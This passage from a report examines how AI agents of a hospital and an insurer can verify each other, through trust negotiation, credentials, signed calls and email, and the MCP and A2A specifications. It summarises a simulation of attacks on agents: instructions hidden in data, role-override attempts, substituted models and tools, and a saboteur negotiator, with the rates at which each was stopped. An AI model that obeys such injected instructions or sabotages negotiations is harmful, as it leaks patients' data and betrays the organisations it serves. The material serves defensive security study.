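Suppose the insurer becomes more cautious and will show $D$ only to a hospital that has already shown $P$. The hospital won't show $P$ until it has seen $D$, so each credential waits for the other. Under the eager strategy, the two sides exchange the other four credentials and then have nothing new to send. Under the parsimonious strategy, the hospital keeps asking for $D$ and the insurer keeps asking for $P$. Software can detect the deadlock because, with three credentials on each side, a negotiation that can succeed will reach a request that unprotected credentials can meet within

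$$2 \times \min(3+1,\ 3+1) = 8$$

requests.

A strategy is complete if it establishes trust whenever the two sides' policies allow some successful sequence of disclosures. Winsborough and colleagues proved that both of their strategies are complete. The eager strategy is complete because it opens with all the unprotected credentials, and no negotiation can open with any others. Receiving extra credentials never prevents a disclosure, so the insurer can reply with at least as much as it would have sent otherwise, and the same holds for every later message. A complete strategy still fails in the deadlock, because no permitted sequence reaches the goal.

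One side can break the circle by relaxing a policy, or both can show their credentials to an authority they trust and let it confirm that the conditions hold. The hospital can also use cryptography to send proof of the consent in a form that only a holder of $D$ can read, so it doesn't have to see $D$ first. Winsborough and Li discuss such protocols in *Safety in Automated Trust Negotiation* (2006), but leave open whether the protocols can break every circle.

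### Strategies that work together

Completeness assumes that both sides follow the same strategy, but two strangers may not. Suppose the hospital uses the eager strategy and the insurer uses the parsimonious one. The hospital sends $L$ and waits for credentials, but the insurer replies with only a request. The hospital concludes that it has unlocked nothing and gives up, even though the policies would have allowed agreement.

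Yu, Winslett and Seamons addressed this in *Interoperable Strategies in Automated Trust Negotiation* (2001) with a protocol whose messages can contain credentials, policies or both. Each side builds trees showing how it might reach the goal. In the hospital's case, the coverage answer is at the root, with $L$ and $P$ below it. $I$ and $D$ are below $P$, and $L$ appears again below $D$. Every branch ends in a credential that anyone may see, so the tree describes a successful negotiation. A circular dependency would make a credential appear twice on the same branch.

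They define a family of strategies whose main rule is that every message must leave the other side with a tree it can extend, unless the trees show that agreement is impossible. Any two strategies from the family will then succeed whenever the policies permit, and either side can switch strategies partway through. For example, a hospital could start with a cautious strategy and switch to a more open one after seeing the insurer's licence. The family is also as large as it can be, because any strategy that works with all its members belongs to it.

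The result depends on each side being willing to show its policies on request. Yu and colleagues left sensitive policies to later work, and those policies turned out to be a serious problem.

### What a reply gives away

Winsborough and Li give the example of two web users, Alice and Bob. Bob has a credential from the US tax authority showing that he has a low income, and his policy is to show it only to registered non-profit organisations. Alice has no such credential. Both visit a property company called SwampLand, which asks them to prove that they have low incomes. Bob's software replies with his policy, asking SwampLand to prove that it is a non-profit. Alice's software has no policy to send, so her negotiation fails. SwampLand can now tell that Bob is the one with a low income, although his software followed his policy exactly.

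The same thing could happen to the patient. An impostor asks the hospital's agent to prove that it holds her consent for a knee operation. If the agent asks for an insurance licence when she is a patient and reports an error when she isn't, the impostor learns whether she is a patient without seeing a credential.

Winsborough and Li's remedy is an acknowledgement policy, which a party uses to protect an attribute whether or not it has that attribute. Alice and Bob both make it a rule to discuss their income only with non-profits, so SwampLand gets the same reply from each. The hospital would likewise ask for an insurance licence whenever anyone mentioned any name.

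They also define what it means for a strategy to be safe. Let $M$ be the adversary and $U$ the attributes that $M$ isn't entitled to know about. Let $E$ and $E'$ be two sets of credentials that the hospital might hold, and let $\text{rel}(E,U)$ be the credentials in $E$ that prove nothing in $U$. A strategy is safe if, for every $M$ and every such pair,

$$\text{rel}(E,U) = \text{rel}(E',U) \;\Rightarrow\; M \text{ gets identical replies in both cases}$$

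The eager strategy, which hands over the most credentials, passes this test because the other side can't tell whether a missing credential doesn't exist or is still locked. Most of the more selective strategies fail the test and leak information about the credentials they withhold.

People with nothing to hide might not bother with acknowledgement policies, which would cast suspicion on those who do. Winsborough and Li suggest that whoever defines an attribute should publish a recommended policy for it, and that software should fetch and apply that policy automatically. The software must do this for every attribute a stranger asks about, because fetching policies selectively would leak information too. The definition doesn't cover statistical guesses. If most hospitals with a transplant licence also run an intensive-care unit, an insurer that sees a hospital's licence can guess that the hospital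 has such a unit.

### Showing only part of a credential

In staged negotiation, the holder of a credential either shows all of it or withholds it. Selective disclosure lets the holder show only part of it. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) says selective disclosure is one of the things made possible by self-sovereign identity, a model in which holders control their own credentials.

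Suppose the hospital's licence lists its specialities, the number of knee operations it performed last year and any conditions imposed after an inspection. The insurer only needs to know that the hospital may perform orthopaedic surgery. In a common design, the regulator doesn't sign the entries directly. For each entry $j$, it picks a random value called a salt and calculates

$$h_j = H(\text{salt}_j,\ \text{name}_j,\ \text{value}_j)$$

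The issuer signs a list of salted hashes, one for each entry, and gives the hospital the signed list, the entries and their salts. The hospital sends the insurer the signed list with the speciality entry and its salt. The insurer recalculates the hash of that entry and finds it in the list. It can't read the other entries, and the salts prevent it from testing guesses such as "conditions imposed: yes".

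A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a statement about a hidden value is true without revealing the value. Suppose the insurer requires at least 200 knee operations a year and the hospital performed 437. The regulator signs a commitment to the number, which hides it but prevents the hospital from changing it later. The hospital subtracts 200 to get 237, writes this in binary as 11101101, and makes a commitment to each digit. It then proves, without opening any commitment, that

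$$n - 200 = \sum_{i=0}^{7} b_i 2^i \quad\text{with each } b_i \in \{0,1\}$$

where $n$ is the signed number. A hospital with 150 operations would have to write $-50$ with these digits, which is impossible. The insurer learns that $n$ is between 200 and 455 and nothing else about it.

These techniques make it easier to go first, because the opening disclosure can be one fact instead of a whole document. They could also have given the hospital options between $F$ and nothing. If a counterpart needed to know that the hospital was solvent, for example, a proof that its rating exceeded a threshold would have been enough.

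These methods still reveal a good deal. Each answer gives the insurer some information, and an insurer that may keep changing the threshold can identify one number among 256 with eight yes-or-no questions. The regulator's signature usually reveals the hospital's country. With salted hashes, the hospital shows the same signed list every time, so two insurers can compare the lists they received and recognise the hospital, unless the regulator issues many copies with fresh salts. No proof can hide the facts that the task requires, since the insurer can't check a patient's policy without knowing whose policy it is.

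Making contact also reveals information. An insurer that receives a lookup from a cancer clinic can infer that one of its policyholders may have cancer. *Beyond DNS* (2025), a design for an index of agents, lets a client read an agent's description from a third party's server, so the agent's own domain gets no record of who was interested. The third party may still log the request, and the protection ends when the clinic contacts the insurer directly.

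Hiding information can also conflict with accountability. A hospital could prove that a valid chain of delegation exists without naming the contractors in it, but the insurer wouldn't know which contractor to block after a fraud. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists as an open problem how much of a chain a system must reveal and whether zero-knowledge techniques can reduce that amount without making rules unenforceable. An arbitrator could keep the names sealed and open them only in a dispute, but both sides would have to trust the arbitrator.

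System prompts raise the same conflict. Somoza's draft has a field for a hash of the prompt. The hash keeps the text private, as Jin and colleagues' guardrail proofs do, but it doesn't show the hospital what the prompt instructs the claims agent to do. The hash also has no salt, so anyone who guesses a short or standard prompt can confirm the guess.

### Why trust negotiation saw little use

Mutual TLS and OAuth became everyday tools, while trust negotiation stayed largely in research papers. Slowness was an early handicap. The first prototype, which Winsborough and colleagues described in 2000, took 8 to 14 seconds per negotiation on a 400 MHz desktop computer. Unoptimised policy checks took up most of that time, so faster computers and better software would have shortened it.

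Usability was a harder problem. In *Open Problems for Usable and Secure Open Systems* (2006), Lee and Winslett argued that users wouldn't understand why a negotiation had succeeded or failed, and that tools for explaining it produced diagrams full of formal logic. Users would also have to manage many cryptographic credentials, though an earlier study had found that most users struggled with a single one for encrypted email. They would have to choose a strategy and write policies in formats that Lee and Winslett compared to assembly language. A policy meant to admit firefighters to a locked building might also admit the fire safety officer from a local restaurant.

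Trust negotiation also required changes to protocols that people already relied on. In a 2006 paper on Traust, a third-party authorisation service, Basney, Welch and their co-authors called such changes slow and bureaucratic. Traust was meant to avoid them by negotiating separately from the existing protocols. *PP-trust-X* (2007) found that no existing system fully addressed privacy, even though trust negotiation was meant to protect sensitive credentials.

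Other critics questioned how much the credentials could achieve. Swarup, of the research organisation MITRE, pointed out that they describe the past and present, so they can't guarantee how a recipient will use information later. The researchers who offered these explanations were trying to make the technology succeed, and none of them measured why organisations didn't adopt it. A shortage of credentials probably also mattered, since a negotiation is pointless if neither side has any to show.

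### What agents change

Agents remove some of these obstacles. Software can store and renew hundreds of credentials, which a person would find tedious, and exchanging seven messages adds little delay when a system may spend 20 seconds composing an answer. Verifiable credentials now have a standard format. MCP and A2A are also young enough that adding a negotiation step should be easier than altering TLS was.

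So far, the revival of trust negotiation has kept the name more than the method of unlocking credentials in stages. Zou and colleagues call one layer of InterSAGE "Trust Negotiation", but its agents check each other's complete identity cards. In Somoza's draft handshake, the agent that starts the contact fetches the other's published statements, then sends references to its own. The other agent replies with references to its statements and an offer. When both sides are sensitive, the draft requires each to present the full set. They may bargain over what the session permits, with at most two counter-offers and a 30-second limit, but no step lets one credential unlock another. This suits an insurer whose licence is already in a public register, but not a patient's consent, which has to stay outside the published statements. The draft is experimental and expires on 30 November 2026.

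*Data Facts* (2026), a scheme for exchanging data between agents, comes closer to staged disclosure. It sorts what an agent offers into three tiers. Anyone can find and use the public tier. Anyone can also find the semi-private tier, but using it requires a credential. Enquiries don't reveal the private tier, so to get a private item an agent must already know its identifier and also be on the owner's trusted list. This prevents the SwampLand problem for private items, but it also prevents a hospital that has never dealt with the insurer from discovering them.

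People still have to write the policies. Somebody at the hospital has to decide who may see a patient's consent, and the two organisations need shared names for their credentials. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) lists minimum disclosure and private ways of discovering what agents can do among the subjects that need research, more than 25 years after the first trust negotiation paper.

Agents also make leakage more dangerous. SwampLand had to wait for Alice and Bob to visit its website, but a hostile agent could ask the hospital about every adult in a city in one afternoon. If the hospital's replies differ even slightly between patients and non-patients, the agent will end up with a list of patients. A hospital that lets unknown agents contact it therefore needs to adopt acknowledgement policies, or limit how many questions they can ask, before it works on a better order of disclosure.

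## Whether a verified counterpart acts as it declared

Suppose the hospital and the insurer have exchanged their licences, delegations and software reports, and the channel is open. The insurer's claims agent has signed a declaration that it will use the patient's diagnosis only to answer the coverage question. The signature doesn't guarantee that the agent will honour the declaration, so the hospital needs evidence of how verified systems behave.

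There is little evidence on whether verified agents act as they declared, and most of it comes from simulations. Telephone and email companies have years of records on signed messages from unknown senders, but those senders are mostly people and ordinary software.

### Fourteen attacks on a simulated federation

The most direct test of whether a verified counterpart acts as it declared is in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026). ATI puts a series of checks in front of an agent, outside its language model. Four of the system's five layers can block a request. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, exchanges public keys with its partners, and may vouch only for its own agents.

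| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Identity | Checks that the caller signed the request with the key behind its identifier |
| Trust | Checks that a partner's authority issued the caller's certificate, and that the certificate is in date and the partner still in good standing |
| Attestation | Compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with the approved versions |
| Policy | Applies three fixed rules each time an agent reads or writes a database |
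| Accountability | Blocks nothing, but records every allowed action in a signed log |

The team simulated eight organisations, each with five agents that handle university work such as admissions and financial aid. The attacks involved two of the organisations. The team ran most of the 14 attack scenarios 75 times, three times with each combination of five wordings and five language models. A panel of five language models then voted on whether each attack had failed.

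Nguyen and Husain started with no checks and added the four blocking layers one at a time. The share of attacks that failed, which they call containment, rose from 43% to 84%. For three scenarios, they tested only the starting point and the layer that mattered, and inferred the other values. On the 11 scenarios they tested at every step, containment rose from 40% to 80%.

| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with four layers | Layer responsible |
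|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% | Identity |
| Stolen or forged certificate | 53% | 100% | Trust |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% | Trust |
| Authority vouching for another organisation's agent | 75% | 100% | Trust |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37% | 100% | Trust |
| Substituted model | 0% | 100% | Attestation |
| Substituted tool | 79% | 100% | Attestation |
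| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% | Attestation |
| Repeat of a completed transaction | 15% | 75% | Policy |
| Order to change another organisation's records | 15% | 71% | Policy |
| Bulk export by a staff member | 96% | 81% | No measurable gain |
| Agent told to override its role | 44% | 67% | None |
| Instruction hidden in data | 51% | 52% | None |
| Private data combined from two offices | 31% | 32% | None, but the log flags it |

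The figures in the first column come from the models' own refusals, because no other defence was in place. Two of the five models never resisted the hidden instruction, while another resisted it 93% of the time, so a company that tested its defences on only one model could get a badly misleading result.

The substituted model in the simulation corresponds to the insurer's weekend swap. The replacement, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did its assigned job, so the change was not apparent from its behaviour and was revealed only by a comparison with the approved model.

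The policy rules worked less consistently because each one checks for a particular action. In one run, the first organisation told the second to mark a student as graduated. The request passed the identity, trust and attestation checks, but the policy layer refused it when the second organisation's agent tried to write to the database. The rule against repeated transactions needs a transaction number, but some models left it out.

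### What the 84% covers

The overall figure is an average over attacks that the designers listed, and they built a layer to deal with most of them. Average containment rose from 38% to 95% for the ten attacks that a layer clearly stops at least some of the time. It rose from 42% to 50% for the three that no blocking layer targets, and nearly all of that increase came from one scenario whose changes Nguyen and Husain attribute to chance. They estimate the noise in their results at 10 to 25 points, which would also explain the apparent decline for bulk exports.

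An attacker who knows how ATI works will choose from the second group. The average therefore overstates the protection against a determined attacker, and the hospital can't use it to estimate how likely the next attack is to fail.

The checks did little harm to ordinary work in the test. The agents completed the harmless tasks in 82 of 90 runs without ATI and 83 of 90 with it, though a drop of several percentage points could go undetected in a sample this small. The runs covered only six tasks, each with one wording. The checks added about 174 microseconds per request, or roughly 0.02% of a one-second model call.

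The policy layer is also stricter than many partnerships could accept. It blocks any write triggered by another organisation's request. An insurer with the same rule could answer a coverage question but couldn't record the hospital's request for pre-approval.

### What the simulation leaves out

All eight organisations ran inside one program, so no signature crossed a network. The attestation layer compared names and hashes instead of checking a signed report from a remote machine. The test included no machine that falsely reported its own software.

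A more serious limitation for two-sided validation is that, in the simulation, the organisation receiving a request checked its own agent's configuration, not the caller's. The paper presents checking the caller's model, tools and prompt as one of its main advances, and Nguyen and Husain's released software can do this, but the results come from the simulation. The software also relies on the caller's machine to report its configuration accurately, because it doesn't yet include hardware attestation. The perfect scores for substituted models and altered prompts are good evidence that comparing configurations works when the measurements are true, but they don't establish that the hospital could catch the insurer making a secret change.

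The scoring had weaknesses too. Four of the five judges were also among the models under test, although the judges agreed on 96% of their votes. In some early runs, three of the models returned empty replies, and the judges may have scored a few of those as real results. The models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat and two small open models, all old or weak by the standards of late 2026. Newer models might refuse more of the attacks on their own, which would reduce the gain from the added checks.

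### Genuine agents that pass on bad instructions

Three of the scenarios involve a counterpart or tool that its users have reason to trust and that passes on something harmful.

In the first case, a student's advising notes contained a hidden instruction to output an attacker's code. The agent reading them was genuine and ran the approved software. The attack failed 51% of the time with no checks and 52% with all four blocking layers, so verification made almost no difference.

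In the second scenario, an attacker had compromised a partner organisation, which supplied shared onboarding material containing a hidden payload. While the partner was in good standing, the agents resisted only 37% of the time, with or without the identity layer. Adding the trust layer stopped nearly every attack, because the test assumed that the receiving organisation had already revoked the partner, which requires someone to discover the compromise first.

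In the third, an attacker replaced a web-search tool with one that returned false content and an instruction to leak data. The models resisted in about 80% of trials, and attestation stopped the rest. The check identified the approved tool by its module and function names. It wouldn't have helped if the genuine tool had fetched a web page containing the same instruction.

Attestation caught changes to the software but not instructions that arrived as data. Guardrails might catch some of these instructions, though those that Jin and colleagues tested made frequent mistakes.

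The same weakness matters for payments. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the security of agents that buy, sell and manage money, and describes 12 ways in which a failure in one part of such a system can cause harm in another without defeating the second part's own defences. For example, a hidden instruction can lead an agent to make a payment its owner never wanted, and the payment system may find nothing wrong with the agent's credentials. The paper marks three of the 12 as more speculative because few studies or incidents support them directly. The survey can help find where harm could spread, but it doesn't measure how often it does.

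### Learning from a partner's conduct

If credentials can't reveal a bad partner, agents might learn to recognise one from experience. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury et al., 2026) tested this with a series of negotiation games called TASMAN.

Five agents, each representing an organisation, negotiated a project. They had to agree on five issues with four options each, and a deal passed if at least four agents accepted it. One agent tried to make every negotiation fail and disguised its obstruction as honest bargaining. The same agents played 20 games. After each game they gave one another trust scores between 0 and 1, which were the only information they could carry into the next game.

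The researchers compared three ways of calculating the scores. In the oldest, the agent reports how often a partner behaved well or badly, and a formula does the rest. Let $p$ be the weight of the good evidence and $n$ the weight of the bad. Then

$$\text{trust} = \frac{p+1}{p+n+2}$$

With no evidence, the score is 0.5. Three units of good evidence and one of bad gives $4/6$, or about 0.67. The version in TASMAN also scales the evidence from each game and gives older games less weight.

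The honest agents were good at spotting the saboteur. By the fifth game in the main setting, they gave it their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and method. But having the scores didn't significantly increase the number of agreements, even though every game contained a deal that all four honest parties could have accepted.

Explicit advice on how to use the scores raised Grok 4.1 Fast's rate of agreement by 9 to 23 percentage points compared with agents that had no scores. None of the methods significantly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate in the main setting, even though it formed more accurate scores than Grok.

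To separate the effect of the advice from that of the scores, Sarker and colleagues also gave Grok the scores it had formed without advice and added only the advice. In a second setting with fewer hard bargainers, the advice raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points. Random scores with the same advice produced no significant improvement, so the agents had held useful information but failed to act on it.

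The reason was that honest agents often failed to see that their own votes were decisive. A deal could survive one rejection, and the saboteur usually supplied it, so all the honest agents had to accept. But an honest agent that wanted better terms often rejected a good offer too. In the main setting, this happened in about 90% of the games in which Gemini's agents had trust scores but failed to reach a deal. The agent holding out had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was decisive.

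These results may not apply to every model. Sarker and colleagues focused on Grok and Gemini because the others they tried either reached agreement in more than 94% of games without help or often accepted deals below their own minimum. The saboteur also only blocked agreements, and an insurer that quietly sold diagnoses would leave far less evidence in a negotiation transcript.

Still, the study gives the hospital a reason not to let the model decide how to use a trust score. Ordinary software could instead suspend contact with any insurer whose score falls below a set level. The score is useful only if the partner keeps the same identity, as the agents in TASMAN did, so it also depends on authentication. It doesn't help at first contact, when there is no history.

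### Signed telephone calls

American telephone companies have been testing the value of verified identity on a much larger scale. Fraudsters often "spoof" a number so that a call appears to come from the victim's bank. A framework called STIR/SHAKEN makes this harder by having the caller's telephone company sign the number.

1. The company that puts the call on the network decides how much it knows about the caller and gives the call a grade of A, B or C.
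2. It signs the number, the grade and its own name, and sends the signature with the call.
3. The company at the other end checks the signature and can use the result to decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

Trusty, a commissioner at the regulator, noted in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026) that telephone companies have been deploying this technology for roughly five years. More than 1,900 companies take part, according to STI-GA (2026), which governs the system.

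TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives the latest monthly figures. TransNexus sells software for blocking robocalls (automated calls) and collects data from hundreds of telephone companies that use it.

| Grade | What the signing company claims | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
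| B | It knows the customer but hasn't verified the right to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It can't make either claim, for instance because the call came from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The grade clearly carries some information, since a call with a C is almost five times as likely to be a robocall as one with an A. But A calls are so common that they still account for a large share of signed robocalls:

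$$\frac{33.8 \times 1.6}{33.8 \times 1.6 + 5.7 \times 3.8 + 8.0 \times 7.8} \approx 39\%$$

This is approximate, because the three grades add up to 47.5% of calls, while TransNexus reports that 54.8% arrive signed. About 1.6% of A calls are robocalls, which is fairly reassuring for a person deciding whether to answer one. But 39% of robocalls carry an A, so a company that blocked all other calls would still let many robocalls through.

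The results for illegal calls are worse. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, collected several estimates in its proposed rules, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor, Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026). One estimate, from Numeracle, a company in the caller-identity business, is that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. Both organisations were arguing for changes to the rules, and neither sample necessarily represents all illegal calls, but the two results are similar.

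The signatures on these calls are valid, but the company's claim about its customer is false. Under the technical standard, each company decides what counts as a right to use a number, and it earns money from the customers it is supposed to vet. In 2024, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that carried a fake recording of President Biden's voice, relying on the customer's own assurance about the numbers.

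Some companies grade calls much more carefully than others. The FCC cites data from the first half of 2025 in which certain leading carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers gave one to 57%. The signer's record may therefore be more informative than the grade. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) advises telephone companies to consider that record when they analyse calls. At that time, the worst robocall signers gave an A to 89.4% of the calls they signed, and by August 2026 the figure for the ten worst had fallen to 71%.

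The hospital could treat credentials for agents in the same way. An insurer's signed statement that its claims agent is authorised deserves more weight if the insurer's past statements have proved true. The hospital can track this only if it can verify who issued each statement.

The other main weakness is that nearly half of calls still arrive unsigned. The signed share rose from 38.0% in September 2025 to 54.8% in August 2026. The framework works only on internet-based networks, and many smaller companies still run older equipment. TNS, which also sells robocall protection, reports that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. While so many honest callers lack signatures, a telephone company can't reject a call just because it is unsigned.

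The total number of robocalls has hardly changed. Briefly's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* cites an index that put the annual total between 50 and 55 billion for five years, with 52.5 billion in 2025. These figures make it hard to argue that authentication by itself has greatly reduced unwanted calls. They don't prove that the signatures failed, because the total includes legal calls such as appointment reminders and might have grown without the signatures.

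### Signed email

Email has a similar system, in which three standards work together. The important difference is that the owner of an email domain signs to vouch for its own messages, instead of having a company vouch for it as a telephone customer does.

- Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner publish a list of the servers that may send mail for the domain.
- DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a signature, which the recipient's server checks against a public key that the signing domain publishes.
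- Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) requires a domain that passed one of those tests to match the domain in the visible "From" line. It also lets the owner ask other servers to reject or quarantine messages that fail.

If the insurer publishes a strict DMARC policy and the hospital's mail server enforces it, a fraudster can't easily send the hospital a message from the insurer's exact domain. Large mail providers have pushed companies to adopt this protection. Since February 2024, Google has required all three email authentication standards (SPF, DKIM and DMARC) from senders of more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users. Google reported that unauthenticated messages to those users fell by 65% that year.

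But a fraudster can register a domain that resembles the insurer's, set up all three standards correctly and pass every test. The security company Darktrace reported that about 70% of the more than 30 million phishing emails it detected in 2024 passed DMARC. Darktrace sells tools for catching such messages, and its customers' mail may not be typical. The figure also leaves out attempts fraudsters abandoned because DMARC would have blocked them, so it can't measure how much fraud the standard prevents.

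An honest sender can also sign a deceptive message that someone else wrote. In April 2025, the software developer Nick Johnson described a fake legal notice he had received from a genuine Google address with a valid DKIM signature. The attacker had created an app and used the text of the notice as its name. Google's systems automatically put the name into a security alert, signed the alert and sent it to the attacker. The attacker forwarded it unchanged, so the signature remained valid. The signature correctly showed that Google had sent the message, but the attacker had written the notice in it. The advising notes in the ATI experiment exploited agents in much the same way.

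Both systems also verify only the sender. A telephone signature doesn't prove to the caller who answered, and DMARC doesn't confirm that a sender has addressed the right insurer. Their track records are therefore evidence about how well a recipient can judge a verified sender, but not about the sender's own risk.

### Finding the culprit afterwards

Signatures can also help establish who was responsible for a leak, even when the checks before contact failed to prevent it. This is a large part of the argument for the identity view.

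ATI's log records the agent behind each action, the model that acted, the time, the tool and a hash of the details. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so altering an entry breaks the chain. Nguyen and Husain tried changing entries and forging signatures, and the verification step caught each attempt. It doesn't detect the deletion of the most recent entries, and anyone who steals the organisation's signing key could write a false history that passes verification.

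The log is most useful for the attack in which one request combined private data from two offices. A legitimate task can look exactly the same, so a rule that blocked the attack would also block legitimate work. The log instead flags such requests for a person to review, but by then the agent has already read the data, and containment stayed at around 30%.

Telephone companies use signatures in a similar way. An industry group traces suspected illegal calls to their source, partly with STIR/SHAKEN information, and the signature identifies the company that vouched for the call. In August 2024, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million over the fake Biden calls that New Hampshire voters had received seven months earlier.

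Tracing a call deters fraud only if the company responsible faces consequences. The FCC found that STI-GA had never on its own initiative permanently revoked a company's right to sign calls, except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It had revoked that right for some companies after the FCC acted against them. It hadn't removed any of the authorities that issue certificates, although FCC staff had heard that some of them issue a disproportionate number of certificates to companies that misuse the grades.

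WGMD's *Attorney General Brown Joins Push For Stronger Robocall Protections* reports that a group of state attorneys general has asked the FCC to require closer vetting of telephone companies and penalties for those that break the rules. The FCC had recently told six companies to fix their robocall protections or risk losing the ability to route calls across the U.S. network.

The FCC asks whether STI-GA should have 10 business days to review evidence against a company, or should suspend it at once in serious cases and investigate afterwards. Immediate suspension would work better for agents, at least where patients' records are at stake. An insurer suspended by mistake can answer coverage questions by telephone for a few days, but a hostile agent with 10 more days of access could copy every record its credentials let it reach.

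## Whether the protocols in use make both sides check

A hospital and an insurer that wanted their agents to check each other today would probably build on MCP or A2A, because much agent software already supports them. The wording of each protocol's specification determines how much checking a conforming system has to do. In these specifications, "MUST" marks an absolute requirement, "SHOULD" a recommendation that developers may depart from for a good reason, and "MAY" a free choice. If only one side MUST check the other, the protocol doesn't guarantee two-sided validation, because the other side can skip its check and still follow the standard.

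### What MCP requires of each side

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server offers tools or data, and a client uses them on behalf of an AI application. The insurer might run its coverage look-up as a server, which the hospital's scheduling agent would reach through a client. The latest version of the protocol was still a release candidate in mid-2026, and the MCP project published the final text on 28 July.

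Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Web-based servers that support it SHOULD follow an OAuth procedure. Servers that run on the same computer as the client and communicate through standard input and output ("stdio") SHOULD NOT follow that procedure; they take their credentials from the local environment instead.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which sets the rules for web connections, recommends that servers authenticate every connection but doesn't require it. It does require servers to check the Origin header, in which a browser names the website behind a request. This stops a malicious website from using a visitor's browser to reach a server on the visitor's own machine. The check can't confirm that a request came from the hospital, because a program that isn't a browser can leave the header out or write anything there. The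 insurer could therefore put its coverage tool online and answer anyone who asked, which would go against the recommendation but wouldn't break a requirement.

If the insurer turns authorisation on, the rules become much stricter.

1. The hospital's agent sends a request without a token. The insurer's server refuses it and points to a file about its access rules.
2. The file names an authorisation server. The agent identifies itself there, preferably with a web address at which the hospital publishes details of its software.
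3. Once the patient approves the request, the agent receives a token for this particular MCP server, which it had to name when it asked.
4. The agent attaches the token to every request. The insurer's server MUST confirm that the token was meant for it, and MUST NOT accept or pass on any other.

The last rule limits the damage a dishonest server can do. If the hospital's agent gives its token to a fraudulent server, that server can't use it at the insurer, because the insurer will see that the token was meant for someone else.

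The July version also added a check that protects the client. Before the agent exchanges its one-time code for a token, it compares the name of the authorisation server that sent the code with the name it recorded at the start. This prevents a hostile authorisation server from tricking the agent into handing over a code that the insurer's server issued. But the name is only recommended (a SHOULD), not required. If it is missing and the server hasn't advertised that it sends one, the agent proceeds without the check. A later version of Model Context Protocol is expected to make the name compulsory.

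None of this shows the hospital that it has reached the right insurer. The agent learns which authorisation server to use from the MCP server, so an impostor can name its own authorisation server and pass every check. The patient might notice a strange address on the login page, but the agent's only technical protection is the server's TLS certificate, which confirms a web address. The hospital has to confirm through another source that the address belongs to the insurer.

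Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) requires every server to answer a query about the protocol versions and features it supports, and recommends that it also give a name and version number. The protocol doesn't verify the name, and clients SHOULD NOT rely on it for security decisions. The reply can also include plain-language instructions for the client's language model. These are convenient when the server is honest, but an impostor could use them to influence the hospital's model before the hospital knew who had written them.

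Earlier versions of MCP began with a handshake in which client and server exchanged information about themselves. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version removed the handshake and protocol-level sessions, so each request now carries its own version number and list of features. This makes large services easier to run, because any copy of a server can answer any request. It also suits people who want every action checked, since a server that uses authorisation must examine a token with each request. But MCP no longer has an opening exchange, which would have been a natural place to add a mutual check.

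### What A2A requires of each side

A2A begins with the Agent Card, which lists an agent's identity, skills, address and authentication requirements. The hospital's agent downloads the insurer's card, meets its authentication requirements, and sends a task. The insurer's agent works on the task, perhaps pausing to ask for more information, until the task is completed, fails, or is canceled or rejected.

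AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, a secondary guide to version 1.0, sets out the main security rules. Live services MUST use HTTPS. The server (here, the insurer) MUST authenticate every incoming request, but the client (the hospital) only SHOULD validate the server's certificate. This is stricter than MCP's minimum but still one-sided. The two can make the checks mutual by choosing mutual TLS, one of the authentication methods a card may require.

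The server's duty to authenticate depends on the requirements in its own card so, on a literal reading, a server whose card lists no requirements has very little to authenticate. A2A Protocol's early documentation also leaves the client to get its keys or tokens outside the protocol. That is sensible for an organisation with an identity system, but it means that two strangers can't use A2A alone to establish who they are.

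An agent's owner can sign its card, though this is optional. The same data can be written with different spacing or in a different order, so the signer first puts the card into a standard form. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the verifier puts the card into the same form, fetches the public key identified in the signature, and checks the signature against it. The official A2A software kits include functions for both sides, so a developer has to connect them but doesn't have to write the cryptography.

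Signatures of this kind can include the address from which to fetch the key. An impostor can therefore sign its own card and direct the hospital to its own key, and the signature will verify. The hospital needs a list of signers it trusts and a rule for what to do when a signer revokes a key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post from a company that sells gateway software, points out that the protocol leaves both to the operator. Even with a good list, a valid signature shows only who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since.

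### Opaque agents and what the protocols leave out

Under A2A's design principle of opaque execution, agents cooperate using the skills they declare and the data they exchange, without revealing their reasoning, memory or tools. The insurer can offer a claims agent without giving its methods to a competitor, and the hospital can use the agent regardless of which company built it.

Because the claims agent is opaque, the hospital can't tell through A2A what it does with a diagnosis, or even whether it did the work or made up the answer. An opaque agent can still provide some evidence. Jin and colleagues' guardrail proofs, for example, show that a public safety program ran inside an agent but keep the agent itself private. The insurer could attach such a proof to its answers, but A2A has no step in which the hospital asks for one.

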